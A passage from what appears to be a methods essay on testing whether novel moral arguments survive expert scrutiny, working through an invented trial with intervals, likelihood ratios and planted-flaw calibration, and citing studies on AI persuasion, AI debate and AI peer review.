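Some changes of mind last longer than others. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. The model responded to the evidence each person gave, and average belief fell by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, 27.4% of these people ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of a control group who talked to the model about something else. The effect did not change significantly after ten days or two months.

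Those original figures came from data with errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a corrected dataset in September 2026. Its samples are slightly smaller, but its summary still gives a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

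These participants already held their beliefs, while an endorser's belief is new. A later study, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026), is a little closer to her situation. It reports that chatbots can also counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging.

Changes in political opinion didn't last as well. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, where the true effect could be zero. The two studies differ in subject, method and length of follow-up, so they don't show why one effect lasted and the other mostly faded. A lasting change also doesn't prove that the reasons for it were good, since false beliefs can last too.

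A follow-up after about a month is worthwhile because endorsers will have had time to look for replies and to forget how well the objections were written. The researcher should contact the re-ask control group, the endorsers who dropped the conclusion and those who kept it, since some who kept it may take weeks to see that an objection works.

At the follow-up, endorsers should say whether they accept the conclusion before restating the strongest objection from memory. An endorser who has returned to the promise conclusion with a new reply to the objection gives the researcher some reason to think it was weaker than it first looked. If she has returned to the conclusion but can't remember the objection, she has probably just forgotten why she changed her mind. The researcher can then show her the objection again and ask what she thinks of it now.

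## Running and reading a trial: a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the figures from named studies.

Suppose 500 moral philosophers take part, and 20 of them already believe at step 1 that forgetting a promise can wrong someone more than deliberately breaking it. The researcher leaves those 20 out of the main analysis and shows the argument to the other 480. Of these, 120 accept the conclusion, 210 reject it and 150 suspend judgment. Only the 120 who accept it continue to the next step.

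### Three groups of 40

Before reading the argument, 48 of the endorsers had rejected the conclusion and 72 had no view. The researcher randomly assigns 16 of the former opponents and 24 of the others to each of three groups.

A week later, all 120 reread the argument. The re-ask control group then answers the original question again. Before answering, a second group reads a weak objection, "Everyone forgets sometimes", padded to the same length as the strong ones, and the third group reads the strongest objections the researcher could collect.

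| Group | Still accept the conclusion | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ask control | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Weak objection | 32 of 40 | 80% |
| Strongest objections | 24 of 40 | 60% |

In the group that read the strongest objections, 40% reversed, but so did 15% of the control group, who were shown no objections. The strongest objections therefore account for 25 percentage points of the reversals, or about 10 people out of 40.

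With groups this small, chance could account for part of the difference. To estimate how much, the researcher multiplies each group's survival rate by its reversal rate and divides by the number of people in the group. This gives 0.85 × 0.15 / 40 = 0.0032 for the control group and 0.60 × 0.40 / 40 = 0.0060 for the other. The square root of their sum is about 0.096, and 1.96 times that is about 0.19, or 19 points. The 95% interval for the 25-point difference therefore runs from about 6 to 44 points.

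The objections probably changed some minds, but they might have changed anywhere from one in sixteen to nearly half. To halve the width of the interval, the researcher would need four times as many endorsers. If a quarter of readers endorse the conclusion, that means 1,920 readers. A trial with groups of 40 would miss a real 25-point effect about one time in four.

The weak objection shows how many people reverse merely because somebody disagrees with them. Here it lowered endorsement by 5 points, which could easily be chance. The strongest objections lowered it by 20 points more than the weak one did, and the interval for that difference runs from just above 0 to about 40. This is some evidence that endorsers responded to the content of the strongest objections. If the weak objection had also lowered endorsement by 25 points, the researcher should have suspected that endorsers were responding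 to the disagreement itself.

### From a survival to a probability

The trial has shown that good objections change minds, but not whether the promise argument is good. To judge that, the researcher needs to know how often good and bad arguments survive the same trial. In a step called *calibration*, the researcher tests two more sets of arguments: well-tested arguments, which critics have attacked for years without refuting, and planted-flaw arguments.

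Suppose that after seeing the strongest objections, 80% of endorsers keep the conclusion of a well-tested argument and 30% keep the conclusion of an argument with a planted flaw. If well-tested arguments stand in for sound ones, one endorser keeping the conclusion gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, in favor of the argument being sound.

Suppose also that a reader of the trial gives the promise argument a 20% chance of being sound. This figure should already take into account that the endorser accepted the argument at step 3, because both calibration rates describe people who did. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.7 gives odds of about 0.67, or a probability of 40%. A single reversal would instead have a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, and would lower the 20% to about 7%.

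The table shows what happens to the 20% as planted-flaw arguments survive more often. The survival rate for well-tested arguments stays at 80%.

| Survival rate of planted-flaw arguments | Likelihood ratio of a survival | 20% after one survival | 20% after one reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 67% | 5% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 40% | 7% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 25% | 11% |
| 70% | 1.1 | 22% | 14% |
| 80% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

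If belief perseverance raises the survival rate of planted-flaw arguments from 30% to 70%, a survival raises the reader's confidence only from 20% to 22%. A reversal still has a slightly larger effect, lowering confidence from 20% to 14%.

The calibration rates are also uncertain. If they came from 32 of 40 endorsers in one group and 12 of 40 in the other, the 95% interval for the likelihood ratio would run from about 1.6 to 4.4. One survival could then raise the 20% to between 29% and 52%.

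*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* provides real figures for questions with known answers. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued against a participant's first answer about COVID-19. Participants kept a correct answer in 69 of 140 such sessions (49%) and a wrong answer in 21 of 83 (25%). Keeping an answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which would raise the probability that the answer was correct from 20% to 33%. Participants who heard a debate and had started out at least 70% confident kept 87% of correct answers and 67% of wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.3.

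The figures suggest that a ratio of 2.7 would be a good result, though philosophers judging moral arguments might do better or worse. They also suggest that when someone still accepts a conclusion after seeing the objections, this is weaker evidence for it if that person was very confident to begin with.

### Forty experts who read the same texts

The group that read the strongest objections produced 24 survivals and 16 reversals. Multiplying all 40 likelihood ratios together gives too much weight to whether one or two philosophers change their minds. The product is about 33, which would raise the reader's 20% to 89%, but if two more endorsers had reversed, the same calculation would have lowered it to 9%.

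Multiplying assumes that the experts' verdicts are independent once we know whether the argument is sound. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) explain why this assumption usually fails. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if its members vote independently and each does better than chance. But jurors all see the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair may mislead all of them, however many there are. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

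The 40 philosophers in the trial all read the same argument and the same objections. If the argument has a flaw that none of those objections exposes, all 40 may miss it.

Dietrich and List's model shows how much this matters. Suppose the texts would lead a perfect reader to accept 87.5% of sound arguments and 25% of unsound ones, and that each expert agrees with the perfect reader 90% of the time. An expert then accepts a sound argument with probability 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 80%. The same calculation gives 30% for an unsound argument. Both rates match the calibration rates above.

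In this model, one survival raises the probability from 20% to 40%, and two raise it to 46%. It can't exceed 47% however many experts agree, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 0.875/0.25 = 3.5. Multiplying the ratios for ten survivals out of ten would have given more than 99.9%.

A later handbook chapter, *Jury theorems*, concludes that in almost all real applications, huge groups are not infallible. Similarly, when Carro and colleagues increased their panels of AI judges from three models to seven, final accuracy did not reliably improve under any of the methods they compared.

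It is safer to treat the 60% survival rate as a single result and compare it with the survival rates of other arguments. Suppose the researcher has run the trial on 20 well-tested arguments and 20 planted-flaw ones, each with 40 endorsers, and that five of the well-tested arguments and two of the planted-flaw ones had survival rates between 50% and 70%. A rate in that range is then 2.5 times as likely for a well-tested argument as for a planted-flaw one, which raises the reader's 20% to about 38%. This ratio is very rough because so few arguments fell in the range.

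This calibration needs 1,600 second endorsements, although each expert could judge several arguments. Extra experts would be more useful if different groups read objections by different writers, since one writer may raise an objection that another missed. The experts would then no longer all depend on the same critics, though they would still all read the same original argument.

### Where the calibration arguments come from

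A critic could fairly object that the likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the two sets of arguments used to estimate it, and that nobody has a certified set of sound, novel moral arguments. Arguments that have withstood decades of criticism are no longer novel, and most philosophers already have a view on them. For instance, few moral philosophers are unfamiliar with Singer's argument about famine relief, and many still reject its conclusion.

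A researcher could instead use arguments of the form "Anyone who accepts these three principles must accept this conclusion" and have software check the proof. Such a claim can be both new and certain, but it doesn't show whether the principles are true. The 80% is therefore a survival rate for arguments that philosophers have not managed to refute.

A different problem with planted-flaw arguments is that the flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Litvak (2026) had this trouble in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* when planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the models quickly found them. Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting important text, such as a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The best system then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed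 the same seven errors, all of them omissions.

Omissions work in moral arguments too. Take the conclusion "Small lies usually wrong people more than big ones" and this argument for it:

- **Premise 1:** The likelier someone is to believe a lie, the more it wrongs her.
- **Premise 2:** People are likelier to believe small lies than big ones.

Premise 1 is plausible only for lies that would do equal damage if believed, and the researcher has deleted that condition. If the researcher restores it, the premises no longer support the conclusion, because small lies usually do less damage.

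*FLAWS* (2025), which had language models insert errors into 623 scientific papers, gives three useful criteria for a planted flaw. The flaw should undermine a main claim, fit its surroundings, and be detectable from the text alone. The missing condition about damage meets all three. A false statement about what Kant wrote would fail the first if the argument didn't depend on Kant, and the third if readers had to look the passage up.

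Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The programmers explained each bug in writing and were asked to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to catch than a set of natural ones. But somebody had already noticed all of those natural bugs, and unnoticed ones may have been harder still. The same limit applies to moral arguments, because researchers can study only the natural flaws that philosophers have found.

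McAleese and colleagues also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, to make sure the tampering wasn't obvious. A researcher could ask a few philosophers outside the trial to guess which arguments contain a planted flaw. If they can often tell from the style alone, endorsers might be able to as well.

### What calibration can still show

If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, the natural ones will survive more than 30% of the time. The ratio of 2.7 would then be too high, but the researcher could still treat it as a rough upper limit on how strongly survival supports a conclusion.

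Grading the flaws by severity makes this limit more useful. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers at three levels: subtle, clear and blatant. On average, almost every AI reviewer found more errors as severity rose. Suppose endorsers keep the conclusion 10% of the time when the flaw is blatant, 30% when it is clear and 60% when it is subtle. Any natural flaw in the promise argument is probably subtle, since 120 philosophers accepted the argument without seeing one. The 60% row of the table is then the best guide, and in that row a survival raises a probability of 20% only to 25%.

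The levels have to be set separately for each kind of flaw. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that "subtle" errors of different types may not be equally hard to detect. A missing condition and a word that changes meaning between premises may differ in the same way.

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the reviewers clean copies of the papers and counted false alarms. The rate was below 10% for most systems. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well in Litvak's test by flagging everything. In the moral trial, the closest equivalent to a false alarm is an endorser abandoning a well-tested argument, and the rate invented for this example is 20%.

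Comparing an intact argument with a damaged copy means that nobody has to certify the intact argument as sound. In the promise argument, Ruth faces a claim that deserves a weight of 10. She gives it 4 when she goes to the concert and 0 when she forgets. A damaged copy could say that the forgetful Ruth gave it 5, because she once wrote the appointment in her diary. She would then fall short by 5 and the Ruth who goes to the concert by 6, so the example would no longer support the conclusion, though it would still be presented as support.

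A researcher could recruit people who accept each version and show them equally strong objections, including one that points out the mistake in the damaged version. If 60% still accept the conclusion of the intact version and 55% still accept that of the damaged version, their verdicts barely depend on the argument. If the figures are 60% and 15%, they can at least recognize this kind of mistake when someone points it out. The researcher can interpret either result without knowing whether the intact argument is sound.

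Calibration is therefore a more reliable way to detect a bad test than to confirm a good one. If experts still believe an argument after an objection directly points out its planted flaw, they are unlikely to do better with natural flaws. But experts who pass this check may still miss natural flaws that no objector has thought of.

### Survivals and reversals, with good or poor reasons

The researcher can learn more by having raters mark the reasons that endorsers give at step 5. The raters shouldn't know which arguments contain planted flaws, and should mark independently before any discussion. Cooper and colleagues kept the original marks when their raters revised them, so readers could see how much the discussion had changed. They also found that strength marks between about 0.2 and 0.8 were harder to settle than marks near the ends of the scale. A researcher who divides reasons into good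 and poor should therefore report how many fell close to the cutoff.

The table divides the calibration results by the quality of the reasons. The two survival rows add up to the earlier rates of 80% and 30%.

| Result | Well-tested arguments | Planted-flaw arguments | Likelihood ratio | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, good reasons | 50% | 10% | 5 | The endorser has answered the objection. This is the best support a single endorser can give the argument. |
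| Survival, poor reasons | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | She may be right, but perseverance or simple dismissal would look the same. |
| Reversal, poor reasons | 12% | 20% | 0.6 | The writing, the critic's apparent authority or common sense may have moved her. Ask again in a few weeks. |
| Reversal, good reasons | 8% | 50% | 0.16 | She has identified a step that seems to fail. The conclusion may still be true on other grounds. |

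If an endorser still accepts the conclusion after seeing the objections, the reader's estimate would rise from 20% to 56% if the endorser's reasons are good, but only to 27% if they are poor. If the endorser gives up the conclusion, the estimate would fall to 13% if the reasons are poor and to 4% if they are good. These figures again apply to one endorser at a time.

The planted-flaw column includes some survivals with good reasons because raters make mistakes. A clever defence of the argument about lies could fool a rater who hadn't noticed the missing condition. Raters may also judge reasons more generously when they agree with the conclusion, so the panel should include people on both sides.

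Now suppose the 40 endorsers who read the strongest objections to the promise argument divide like this:

- 10 keep the conclusion for good reasons;
- 14 keep it for poor reasons;
- 7 drop it for poor reasons;
- 9 drop it for good reasons.

The promise argument did worse than a typical well-tested argument and better than a typical flawed one. Only a quarter of the group could defend its conclusion well, compared with half for the well-tested arguments. But 22.5% found a good reason to drop the conclusion, compared with 50% for the planted-flaw arguments.

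The next step is to give the ten good defences to the people who wrote the objections. Several endorsers may have replied that forgetting shows how little the appointment mattered to Ruth. If the objectors can answer this, a second round with new endorsers would test the argument more severely than adding 40 more people to the first.

### What to fix beforehand

The researcher should settle and publish these things before collecting any answers:

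- **The texts.** This includes the argument, the objections, the instructions and the exact question. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* is a good model here, because its researchers published the full text of their prepared counterarguments and the prompts that produced them.
- **The main comparison.** Here it is the strongest objections against the re-ask control. The plan should also say what counts as a reversal and how long endorsers wait between answers.
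- **The sample.** The plan should say how many endorsers the trial needs and when recruitment will stop. Stopping as soon as the result looks convincing would exaggerate it.
- **The calibration arguments.** Somebody other than their writer should confirm that each planted flaw really is one. The writer should also record an explanation of it, as the programmers did for their bugs.
- **The marking.** Raters need to know what counts as a good reason before they read any answers.
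- **Missing answers.** Suppose four people in the group that read the strongest objections never finish, and 24 of the other 36 keep the conclusion. The survival rate is then 67% among those who answered. Among all 40 it could be anything from 60% to 70%, depending on what the missing four would have said.

The researcher should also decide which subgroups to compare. Suppose 7 of the 16 former opponents in this group keep the conclusion (44%), compared with 17 of the 24 who had no earlier view (71%). With so few people, even a gap this large could be chance. A researcher who makes ten such comparisons should report all ten.

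### What to report

Readers need enough detail to do the calculations again with their own assumptions. A full report would include:

- how many experts began the trial, already believed the conclusion, endorsed it, rejected it or suspended judgment;
- the number of survivals and reversals in every group, with an interval for the main difference;
- the survival rate of each calibration argument separately, since an average of 30% could hide one flawed argument that survived 90% of the time;
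- the number of endorsers in each row of the table of reasons, with some typical answers;
- how confident the endorsers were before and after the objections;
- which models wrote or rated anything, and on what dates.

The dates matter because, as Litvak notes, companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Confidence is worth reporting because it may help separate better verdicts from worse ones. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people's answers after a debate were correct 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. This pattern may not hold for moral conclusions.

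The researcher should report a likelihood ratio instead of a final probability for the argument, because readers will start with different probabilities. A ratio of 2.5 moves one reader from 10% to 22% and another from 50% to 71%.

Of the endorsers who read the strongest objections, 60% still accepted the conclusion. The researcher should print this figure beside the estimated share of all 480 readers, because 60% alone sounds like majority support and leaves out the 360 philosophers who never endorsed the conclusion. If all 120 endorsers had read those objections and responded at the same rate, only 72 of the 480 readers, or 15%, would still have accepted it.

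The reasons given by people who never endorsed the conclusion also matter. Suppose 200 of the 360 wrote at step 3 that never thinking of a claim isn't the same as giving it no weight. They had found the strongest objection themselves, and it kept them from endorsing the conclusion. The survival rate leaves them out, so it understates the objection's effect.

Some of the 360 might also change their minds if they saw a good reply to the objections. The researcher could ask all of them the same question again, after showing a random half the best defence that the remaining endorsers wrote. If many more people in that half now accept the conclusion than in the other, the researcher should report this alongside the 25-point drop caused by the objections.
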